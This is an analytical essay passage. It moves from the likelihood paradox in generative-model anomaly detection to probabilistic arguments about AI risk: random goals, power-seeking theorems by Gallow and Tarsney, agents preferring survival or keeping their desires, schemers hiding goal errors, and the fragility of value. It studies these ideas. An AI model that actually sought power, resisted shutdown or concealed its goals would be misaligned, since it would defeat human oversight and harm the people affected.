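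Glow gave the house numbers the higher density. The average surprise was 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of about 2<sup>3300</sup> in density. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density.

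Despite these densities, samples from the CIFAR-10 model never looked like house numbers. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that the house numbers are like the centre of a Gaussian, in that they have a high density but lie outside the typical set. They noted that the clothing model never generated an all-black image, even though that image had the highest density of any input tested on it.

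They therefore tested whether the average density of a batch of images was too far above or below the training average. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, while wrongly flagging about 1 per cent of batches of CIFAR-10 images. The test failed in other cases. One model trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range of densities as clothing, so the test flagged only about 1 per cent of the letter batches, even with 25 images in each.

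#### The dispute over the cause

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. That explanation requires house numbers to belong to the distribution that CIFAR-10 came from, where they have high density but are almost never drawn. They think it more plausible that even unlimited draws from that distribution would never produce a house number. If so, the correct density for house numbers is zero, and the model's estimate is wrong.

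A very small error can make a model assign its highest probabilities to the wrong kind of image. Imagine a million possible photographs, all equally probable, and 10,000 images of house numbers with a true probability of zero. A model that mistakenly moves 1.1 per cent of the probability to the house numbers makes each of them more probable than any photograph. Yet it still generates photographs about 99 per cent of the time, and its average log-probability on photographs barely changes. If there were only 100 house numbers, moving slightly more than 0.01 per cent of the probability would make each of them more probable than any photograph.

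Zhang and colleagues also question whether the typical set is the right way to separate familiar sequences from foreign ones. If a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, replacing one sequence in its typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't by themselves justify treating all heads as foreign. This is a good objection to defining the unfamiliar by typicality, but it doesn't undermine the equipartition property, because adding or removing one sequence has almost no effect on the probability that a draw falls in the set.

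Le Lan and Dinh object to the use of density. Pixel values are one of many ways to record a picture, and a reversible change of format can change which of two pictures has the higher density. Even a perfect model of the density could therefore rank an unfamiliar picture above a familiar one. Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can raise a density of zero, so the problem disappears if pictures of house numbers are impossible under the original distribution. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes every density positive, and that intuitions about which regions of a high-dimensional space overlap may be unreliable.

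The experiments suggest that model error explains this particular failure. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and generic transformations of images, and that changing the architecture improved detection. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some models of another type do give the foreign images lower density. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to lower the density of foreign images and found that it could still fit the familiar ones well. In each case, changing the model changed the result even though the pixel format stayed the same. But the point about coordinates is still a general warning that high density need not mean a picture is familiar, even when the model has made no mistake.

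Researchers still disagree about the details. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) emphasizes the entropy of each dataset, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an entropy-based account. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) is closer to Zhang and colleagues, and rejects the assumption that the two kinds of image overlap. *SCOPED* (2025) applies the idea of typicality to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) suggests that the effect also depends on the kind of data.

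Both explanations allow a small region to have a very high density and a negligible probability, so they don't conflict over what the image models generate. They differ over whether the true distribution also has such a region where the house numbers are, or only the model does.

### When the mode is representative

With few enough tosses, the most probable sequence of the biased coin is an ordinary result:

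| Tosses | Probability of all heads | Average number of tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10<sup>−46</sup> | 100 |

An outcome with many dimensions can still have a highly probable mode if its total entropy is low. The mode's surprise can't exceed the average surprise, so its probability is at least 2<sup>−H</sup>, where H is now the entropy of the whole outcome. If H is 0.1 bits, the mode comes up at least 93 per cent of the time, however many parts the outcome has.

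Even when each part has low entropy, the most probable sequence becomes unlikely if there are enough parts. A coin that lands heads 99.99 per cent of the time gives all heads in about 90 per cent of runs of 1,000 tosses, but in a run of a million tosses the chance is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Language behaves similarly. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that some next tokens become almost perfectly predictable to a model after a lot of preceding text. But even if the most probable token had a 99 per cent chance of appearing at every step, a passage of 1,000 tokens would consist entirely of most probable tokens only about once in 23,000 times.

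The mode can also be representative when the total entropy is high, if a few outcomes hold much of the probability. Suppose a machine prints 1,000 heads with probability 0.6 and otherwise tosses a fair coin 1,000 times. The entropy is about 401 bits, yet the mode, all heads, comes up in 60 per cent of runs. Equipartition fails here because the tosses depend on a shared first step. The surprise per toss is close to 0 bits in most runs and close to 1 in the rest, never near the average of 0.4. A distribution over goals or over network behaviours could have this form, and an argument about the most probable goal or behaviour would then apply to a large share of the draws.

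Where none of these conditions holds, how misleading the mode is depends on the question. All heads agrees with a typical run of the biased coin on about 900 of the 1,000 tosses, while two typical runs agree with each other on only about 820. The mode is therefore the better guess for any particular toss. But if a single tail is enough to set off an alarm, the mode is misleading, because the alarm stays silent for all heads but goes off in practically every actual run. The most probable version of a goal with many independent parts could mislead in the same way if one wrong part were enough to make the goal dangerous.

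## What a randomly drawn goal is like

Suppose a goal is described by the weight it gives to each feature of the world. With 10,000 features, a goal is a list of 10,000 numbers, some positive and some negative. An agent with that goal judges a change in the world by multiplying the change in each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Doubling every weight would not change the agent's choices, so only the list's direction as a vector matters. In this simplified picture, human values are another direction in the same space.

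If we draw a goal with every direction equally likely, in so many dimensions it will almost always be nearly perpendicular to human values. The cosine between the two has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The chance that it exceeds 0.1 is about 6 in 10<sup>24</sup>, and the chance that it falls below −0.1 is the same. So a random goal practically never resembles or opposes human values, even slightly.

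If an AI moves the world 100 units in the direction of such a goal, it typically moves the world about 1 unit along the direction of human values, and is as likely to move it backwards as forwards. On this model alone, a random goal does people no harm on average. The argument that most goals are dangerous therefore needs further premises, usually that the AI optimizes hard, competes with people for resources, and seeks power.

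### How an unrelated goal could do harm

Hard optimization can be enough by itself, because people depend on many things staying roughly as they are. In the model above, each extra degree of warmth is worth as much as the last, but people want the temperature to stay within a range. In a slightly better model, the ideal world is one unit away in the direction of human values, and the world's value to people falls with the square of its distance from that ideal. Moving the world a distance s towards a goal with cosine c changes its value by cs − s²/2.

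An AI that shares human values exactly (cosine c = 1) does best by moving the world 1 unit, which gains 0.5. With a typical random goal (c = 0.01), a move of 0.01 gains 0.00005, but any move longer than 0.02 does harm. A move of 1 loses 0.49, or 0.51 if c is −0.01. So it hardly matters which random goal a weak optimizer has, and a strong optimizer does about the same large damage with nearly any random goal.

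Competition for resources can also cause harm, even if people don't dislike change. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when leaving something out of an objective leads to disaster. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a robot is given an objective that includes only some of them. A single constraint links all the attributes, so giving up a little of any one makes room for more of any other.

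Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and quality, because they are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and the others at 7, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and quality are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

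Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles down at all, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. That need not be a disaster, and in the example a total of 14.1 is only a little worse than the start. To guarantee an outcome worse than any level one cares to name, they need more:

- The robot pushes its objective as high as it can go, and the objective never changes.
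- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the human. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical conditions, are enough for this.
- At least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough.

Under these conditions it doesn't matter which attributes the designer leaves out or which algorithm the robot uses. The second condition is also necessary, because without it the robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while the human's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

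The result no longer holds if the robot must leave the unmentioned attributes as they are. It also fails if the human can keep replacing the objective with one that covers whatever matters most at the time, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this remedy depends on the robot not hindering the updates, which is one reason the question of power matters.

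The incomplete objective in this model is very different from a random goal. People want more of everything it mentions, whereas a random direction gives a negative weight to about half of the things people value. An objective that matched human values on 9,999 of 10,000 features and left out one of average importance would have a cosine of 0.99995 with them. It could still be disastrous under the conditions above, because the danger in this model comes from the omitted feature rather than from a low cosine.

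### Is power worth pursuing?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a version of the third premise in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. They argued that some things, such as survival, self-improvement and resources, would help an agent reach almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that the thesis conflates the claim that these things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal with the claim that agents will pursue them.

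The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and will probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent usually has several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. It would have to care very little about everything else to accept disempowering humanity in exchange for power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

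These objections show a gap in the inference, but they don't establish how often an agent with an unknown goal would choose power. Two philosophers have tried to find out by drawing goals at random.

#### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assigns each of a finite number of possible worlds a number for how much the agent desires it. His space of goals has one dimension for each possible world, not one for each feature. He draws the numbers independently, each from a distribution symmetric around the same expected value. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average desirability of the worlds that might follow, weighted by their probabilities.

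An agent with a randomly drawn goal is exactly as likely to prefer one act as any other act it is compared with. The difference between the two acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent random numbers, each distributed symmetrically about the same value, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. If the agent can only choose between seizing resources in a single step and leaving them alone, it is equally likely to prefer either.

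With three or more acts, the agent is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Gallow also assumes here that all the desirabilities come from the same bell curve. If an act is certain to produce one particular world, its expected utility varies as much between random agents as the desirability of a single world does. If it might produce any of 100 worlds with equal probability, its expected utility varies only a tenth as much, so the act will rarely be very attractive or very unattractive. Given one certain act and two uncertain ones of this kind, the agent picks the certain one about 48 per cent of the time and each of the others about 26 per cent. In Gallow's own illustration the effect is smaller, with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that in a choice among n acts whose outcomes are all distinct, each act has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>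 of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

The agent is also biased towards acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait and choose among four others tomorrow. If each of the five is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits 80 per cent of the time. A related bias favours keeping its present desires. In Gallow's example, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first. If the way it gets a prize counts as part of the outcome, keeping its desires offers two possible outcomes and changing them offers one. If all three are equally likely to be its favourite, the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

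A preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with a randomly drawn goal will often play.

The biases can also conflict. Suppose that shutting down is certain to lead to one world, while surviving lets the agent choose among nine others, each also certain. An agent with a randomly drawn goal then chooses to survive 90 per cent of the time. But if each of the nine options could lead to any of 100 worlds with equal probability, it chooses to survive only about 56 per cent of the time, because hardly any of the uncertain options is very attractive. When a reader raised a case in which the biases conflict, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would have the larger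 effect.

He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default, partly because "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

#### Tarsney's random utilities

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the draw. He gives each of a finite set of outcomes a utility between 0 and 1, and places three conditions on the probability distribution over these utilities. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change the probability, so that no outcome is favored in advance. Every region of possible utility functions with positive volume must have positive probability. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero. The utilities don't have to be independent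 of one another or symmetric about their mean.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, a lottery being a set of probabilities for the outcomes. He proves several results about a choice between two positions, of which these are the main ones:

- If one position offers every lottery that the other does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it.
- If it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction, a random agent chooses it with probability 1.
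- If it only offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some more, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but perhaps no more likely.

Survival fits the first result fairly well, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power come close to fitting the second. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and then neither result strictly applies.

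Tarsney doesn't say how much more likely a random agent is to choose the powerful option, except where the probability is 1. The difference can be large. If one position guarantees a particular outcome and the other lets the agent choose between that outcome and nine others, a random agent chooses the second about 95 per cent of the time. But a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the agent wants the extra power much. If the second position adds only the option of a one-in-a-thousand chance of some other outcome, a random agent still chooses it 75 per cent of the time, because it prefers the extra option in half of cases and picks a position at random in the rest. Yet it would give up almost nothing to get that option.

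How much an agent would risk for power depends on what it can get without power. Tarsney suggests calculating this by drawing each utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes, and an agent that tries to seize complete control gets its favourite outcome if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails. If not trying leads to an even lottery over all 1,000 outcomes, it is worth very close to 0.5 to almost every random agent. Nearly all of them would try with a 60 per cent chance of success, and almost none with a 40 per cent chance. If agents that didn't try could instead choose among nine of the outcomes, the average value of not trying would rise to 0.9, and a typical agent would need about a 90 per cent chance of success.

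In many situations, Tarsney's assumptions don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves the other nine equally probable. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent and leaves the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that likes everything except one outcome prefers to rule that one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 against 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise its probability, which gives it 0.25 against 0.11. Which option most random agents choose therefore depends on whether the distribution produces mainly agents that are easy to please or hard to please. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the more likely choice for every distribution that meets his conditions.

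Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no utility function ranks anything above it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about AI systems with a good chance of near-total control than about systems with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options.

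Even then, the AI could gain power without people losing any. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends are ordering pizza and each will gladly accept whatever any of the others suggests, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents must compete for power, at least to some extent, when they want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the conditions for that to future work.

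Gallow's and Tarsney's results conflict less than their conclusions might suggest. Both find that a random agent tends to favour positions with more options. They disagree about whether having more options counts as power, and about whether the way an agent reaches an outcome is part of the outcome. Gallow thinks that in the real world it is, so having something after taking over the world and having it without taking over are two outcomes with unrelated values. This leaves little room for anything to be merely a means. Tarsney gives an outcome the same value however the agent reached it. He expects that allowing for preferences about how outcomes are reached would weaken the strongest results but perhaps not the others, since an agent with unknown desires is as likely to want power for its own sake as to dislike it.

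A modest bias may be enough to matter in the debate about catastrophe. Tarsney says that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. However, neither he nor Gallow argues that real AI systems will have random goals. Gallow assumes this for the sake of argument, and Tarsney leaves the question open.

### What most goals are like, and which goals are likely

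Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known pessimists about AI, wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing with the galaxy that people would value. He argued that it would be very unlikely to want a varied civilization of conscious beings with interesting lives. Gyges quotes the passage in *Counting Arguments and AI* and compares it to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because most possible proteins do nothing.

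Yudkowsky's claim is plausible as a statement about random utility functions. If an AI is powerful enough to reshape the galaxy and its goal is nearly perpendicular to ours, we should expect it to produce hardly anything we value. *My take on What We Owe the Future* uses the premise conditionally, estimating a 95 per cent chance that if AI systems unintentionally disempowered humanity, the result would be an existential catastrophe, since optimizing for most values would lead to a nearly worthless world. Gyges objects instead to the inference from random goals to the goals of systems that people build.

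In the online discussion of Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments, a defender of the pessimistic view accepted that the argument needs a measure, but replied that most goals are misaligned with human values under every measure that seems reasonable. The cosine calculation supports this for measures that spread probability widely over thousands of features. But a measure that describes what training produces might not spread probability widely at all, and the dispute is about whether it does.

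The philosopher Will MacAskill raised the same difficulty in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He objected that we can infer little about which goals are likely from what most goals are like. Most of the directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that is little evidence about his chances of hitting it when he aims. He still takes the danger seriously. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 per cent, and said that he is towards the optimistic end.

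Defenders of the book's argument answered that it depends on developers aiming badly as well as on the size of the space. One of them changed MacAskill's example to a musket fired at a target somewhere beyond the Moon, where we can be confident of a miss even though the shooter aims. Another agreed that a large space of values is a poor argument by itself, and said it works only together with the claim that training pushes weakly towards the right goals.

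In the model of goals as directions, a randomly drawn goal has about a 6 in 10<sup>24</sup> chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the target, so reaching that cosine takes about as much selection as halving the set of goals 77 times. A cosine of 0.9 takes about 12,000 halvings. Blind search has no realistic chance of achieving that, but it amounts to only 1.2 yes-or-no answers per feature. If human values give the features bell-curve weights, a process that learned only whether each weight was positive or negative, and made them all the same size, would reach a cosine of 0.8. Modern training data contain far more information than such a process would need.

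So a small target is not much of an obstacle if training gives information about every feature that matters. The pessimist's best reply is that it might not. If a feature never varied in training, or varied only together with another, developers can't tell from the training data what weight the system gives it. Another participant in the discussion of counting arguments described an experiment on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, which is encouraging, but the researchers had to know which two things to separate. The disagreement therefore depends on how well developers can find and correct such gaps, and the size of the space of goals doesn't settle that.

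### How well the model fits real goals

Treating a goal as a direction assumes that the agent always wants more of any feature with a positive weight, and values each extra unit equally. Many goals aren't like that. In an example from Gallow, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a galaxy, and stopping to acquire one would delay the milk. Diminishing returns also change the outcome. Suppose an agent divides a fixed amount of resources among 10,000 features, all with positive weights, and a unit of each takes the same amount of resources to produce. If its goal is a simple weighted sum, it puts everything into the feature with the highest weight. If its satisfaction with each feature grows with the logarithm of the amount, it divides the resources in proportion to the weights. A feature with a ten-thousandth of the total weight then gets a ten-thousandth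 of the resources, which might be plenty for humans if the agent has a galaxy to divide.

The number of features matters less than how independently their weights vary. If an AI's goals were built from ten broad concepts, each fixing the weights of a thousand features, the space would effectively have ten dimensions. If human values were built from the same concepts, their cosine with the AI's goals would have a spread of 0.32 and would exceed 0.1 about 38 per cent of the time. Gyges argues that current systems' goals are unlikely to be free of human concepts, because the systems learn from data that people produced and people choose what to train them for. But sharing our concepts wouldn't make a system share our values, and cosines as low as −0.3 would also become common.

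A more basic difficulty with Gallow's draw is that it treats an agent's desires about different worlds as independent. If 300 yes-or-no features describe the world, there are 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, possible worlds, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical agent could store an unrelated desire for each of them. Any goal that fits inside a machine has to follow some pattern, so how much the agent likes some worlds is evidence of how much it likes similar ones. This especially affects the tendency to avoid leaving things to chance, which depends on good and bad surprises cancelling out across the worlds an act might lead to. They cancel much less if those worlds are similar and the agent values them alike. Gallow agrees that his way of spreading probability over desires is the natural place to object, but asks critics to say what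 distribution they would use instead.

It's also doubtful that a random draw would produce an agent with a goal at all. Gallow and Tarsney both draw only the desires at random, and attach them to an agent that already plans perfectly. But as Gyges points out, the nearest thing to a random mind in modern AI is a large untrained network, and such networks output either nothing or noise. A system that can pursue a goal effectively has been through a great deal of selection, and the process that made it capable also had many opportunities to shape what it pursues. This is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, because the thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not which of them training will produce.

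## Why the answer comes out as "almost all" or "almost none"

Suppose the goal that developers intend has 1,000 parts, and training gets each part wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The fully correct goal is the most probable single result, but its probability is only 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 4 in 100,000. As with the biased coin, the most probable outcome is not typical. Training usually produces a goal with about 10 errors, give or take 3.

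Some errors may do no harm, so let a goal count as dangerous only if it has more than k errors. The chance that training produces a dangerous goal is then:

| Errors tolerated (k) | Error rate 0.01 (average of 10 errors) | Error rate 0.001 (average of 1 error) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 42% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 20 | 0.15% | about 6 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

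At the higher error rate, 0.01, almost all goals are dangerous if the number of errors people can tolerate, k, is 3, and almost none are if k is 20. Cutting the error rate to 0.001 also changes the answer, lowering the chance of danger for k = 3 from 99 per cent to about 2 per cent. At an error rate of 0.01, k could be anything from 0 to 1,000, but only the 15 values from 3 to 17 give a chance of danger between 1 and 99 per cent.

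The range of intermediate cases narrows further as the number of parts grows. Suppose people can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of the parts. With 1,000 parts, the chance of danger rises from 1 to 99 per cent as the error rate rises from about 0.5 to 2 per cent. With a million parts, the same increase in danger occurs as the error rate rises from 0.977 to 1.023 per cent.

So in this model the verdict depends on how the average number of errors compares with the tolerance, and we can't work out either number from the size of the space. If each part can be wrong in only one way, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible goals, and only about 3 in 10<sup>260</sup> of them have 20 errors or fewer. Yet training with an error rate of 0.01 produces one of those goals 99.85 per cent of the time. If the tolerance is 20, the pessimist's conclusion is therefore false, even though the count is correct. If the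 tolerance is 3, the conclusion is true because training makes 10 errors on average, not because of the count.

The number of parts does matter if the error rate is fixed, because a goal with ten times as many parts then averages ten times as many errors. A goal with 10,000 parts would average 100 errors, so almost no such goal would stay within a tolerance of 20. But if each part mattered less in the larger goal, people could probably tolerate more errors.

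### Sharp thresholds

Sudden switches of this kind don't only happen when we count errors. Russo (1982), in *An Approximate Zero-One Law*, proved a general result that grew out of percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled sites on a grid join up into long chains. In the language of goals, it concerns any event that depends on which parts are wrong. A part is pivotal if, with all the other parts as they are, switching it between right and wrong changes whether the event happens. The theorem has three conditions:

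- The parts go wrong independently, all with the same probability x.
- The event is monotone, which here means that a further error can never undo it.
- No single part is pivotal with more than some small probability, whatever x is.

These conditions imply that there is a critical error rate x<sub>0</sub>. For any margin ε, if the probability in the third condition is small enough, the event has probability at most ε when x is below x<sub>0</sub> − ε, and at least 1 − ε when x is above x<sub>0</sub> + ε.

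The proof uses the fact that the slope of the event's probability as x increases equals the average number of pivotal parts. In the example with k = 10, a part is pivotal when the other 999 have exactly 10 errors, which happens 12.6 per cent of the time at an error rate of 0.01. On average, about 126 parts are pivotal, so raising the error rate by 0.001 adds about 12 percentage points to the chance of danger. A probability can't rise by more than 100 points in total, so it can rise this steeply only over a narrow range of error rates. *On Russo's Approximate Zero-One Law* (Talagrand, 1994) proved that the slope must be large if the event doesn't depend much on any one part.

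It can be hard to check how often each part is pivotal, but Friedgut and Kalai (1996) showed in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold* that symmetry can replace the third condition. It is enough for the event to be monotone and symmetric in its n parts, meaning that we can move any part to any other part's place, rearranging the rest if necessary, without affecting the event. For a given margin, the width of the transition then shrinks at least as fast as 1/log n. This covers every monotone property of a random network in which each pair of points is directly linked with the same probability, such as whether there is a route between every two points.

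A transition can be narrow in absolute terms and still cover a wide range of error rates in relative terms. If a single error is enough for danger (k = 0), the chance of danger climbs from 1 to 99 per cent as the error rate goes from 0.001 to 0.46 per cent. That is less than half a percentage point, but the higher rate is about 460 times the lower one. In *Sharp Thresholds of Graph Properties, and the k-sat Problem*, Friedgut used a stricter sense of "sharp", which compares the width of the transition with the critical probability. He found that when a monotone network property is not sharp in this sense, it is approximately the property of containing at least one of a short list of small patterns, such as a triangle of three connected points. The counterpart for goals would be a danger that comes from one error, or a small combination of errors, rather than from a general accumulation.

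Real goals may not meet the conditions. One error can cancel another, for instance if a system's goals wrongly include both seizing power and being switched off, and then danger is not monotone. In an extreme and artificial case, where a goal is dangerous whenever it has an odd number of errors, the chance of danger is almost exactly 50 per cent at an error rate of 0.01 and stays there at 0.1 and 0.5.

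### Shared causes

The errors in a goal could easily have a common source. If developers reward the wrong thing, or the training data leave out some kind of situation, many parts of the goal may go wrong together. Suppose the 1,000 parts come in groups, and the parts in each group are either all right or all wrong. If each group goes wrong with probability 0.01, the average number of errors is still 10.

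| Parts in each group | Spread of the number of errors | Chance of more than 3 errors | Chance of more than 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 99.0% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 63% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 31 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1% | 1% |

With groups of 100, it no longer matters whether people can tolerate 3 errors or 20, because most goals have no errors and the rest have at least 100. Shared causes make the cautious developer with a tolerance of 3 safer and the relaxed developer with a tolerance of 20 less safe, but they don't change the average number of errors.

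*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a possible shared cause of the most extreme kind. Grace expects that an AI trained to have human-like goals will usually end up with something close to them. The exception is a schemer, whose real goal could be almost anything. Suppose one trained system in ten is a schemer, and the others have an error rate of 0.001 and a tolerance of 20. The chance of danger is then 10 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the schemers, so making the other systems' goals more accurate would hardly reduce it.

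### Parts that matter more than others

Suppose that errors are independent again and people can tolerate 20 ordinary ones, but an error in one critical part is enough for danger. The chance of danger rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The critical part is pivotal in almost every case, so Russo's third condition fails, and the chance of danger can't fall below that part's error rate.

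With m critical parts, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99<sup>m</sup>. That is about 10 per cent for 10 critical parts, 50 per cent for 69 and 99 per cent for 459, so intermediate answers are common when danger comes from a moderate number of critical parts. Developers who knew which parts were critical could also concentrate on them. Reducing the error rate for 69 critical parts from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lower the chance that any of them went wrong from 50 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

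### Not knowing the error rate

Nobody knows the error rate of a real training process, or whether it makes sense to speak of a single rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.001, and the tolerance is 3. The chance of danger is 99.0 per cent at the first rate and 1.9 per cent at the second, which averages to about 50 per cent. Using the average error rate of 0.0055 instead would give 80 per cent, which is wrong because the rate is not 0.0055 under either hypothesis.

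This 50 per cent describes our ignorance. If developers trained a hundred systems in the same way, we should expect either nearly all of them to be dangerous or nearly none, and we don't know which. Training a second system would therefore be a poor hedge against the first one being dangerous.

It also means evidence about the error rate is very useful. If developers could check 500 parts of one system's goal and found no errors, the lower rate would become much more likely, and the chance of danger for the next system trained the same way would fall from 50 to about 3 per cent. This assumes the developers would recognize an error if they saw one, and that the system isn't hiding any.

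With a wider spread of possible error rates, the chance of danger is roughly the probability that the true rate exceeds the tolerable rate. For example, someone might think the rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.1, with each factor of ten equally likely. If the tolerance is 10 errors in 1,000, only rates between 0.01 and 0.1 are dangerous, so the chance of danger is about a third. A person can therefore accept the mathematics of concentration and still hold a moderate view of the risk, as Carlsmith does about scheming.

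### Is value fragile?

The old dispute about whether human values are fragile is about how much error people could tolerate in an AI's goal. Fragility is different from complexity. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky uses "complexity" to mean that an AI would need a lot of information in its preferences to do the right thing without consulting people any further. In the model, complexity is the number of parts, so a goal with 1,000 parts is equally complex whether people can tolerate 3 errors or 900.

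*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) makes the best-known case for fragility. Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of making a discovery or finding love, but didn't care whether it had really done so, would settle for the feeling. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience could fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody would enjoy. Yudkowsky thinks such a loss would be permanent, because no remaining mind would want to restore the missing value.

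Yudkowsky claims only that more than one omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. In the model, this means there is more than one critical part, which doesn't by itself make disaster likely. With ten critical parts and an error rate of 0.01, all ten come out right about 90 per cent of the time. Near-certain disaster requires either hundreds of critical parts or a much higher error rate. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about a high error rate, since its central claim concerns futures shaped by goals that don't inherit human values reliably and in detail.

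#### Missing parts and small distortions

Grace replies that leaving something out entirely is the wrong kind of error to worry about. A face without a nose doesn't look human. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. She thinks forgetting boredom is the same kind of mistake, which people would make if they wrote down human values from memory. An AI that learned our values from many examples would be more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and more data would make the errors smaller.

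She also doubts that slight errors would be disastrous. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. If we can accept a future shaped by other people's values, the target is a region rather than a single point. Nobody knows how close to our values is close enough, and Grace says she can't describe a utility function that is very near a human one but catastrophic.

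Whether many slight errors add up to a disaster depends on how the parts combine. Suppose each of the 1,000 parts comes out 99 per cent as good as it should be. If the value of the result is the average of the parts, we get 99 per cent of what we wanted. If it is their product, we get 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004 per cent.

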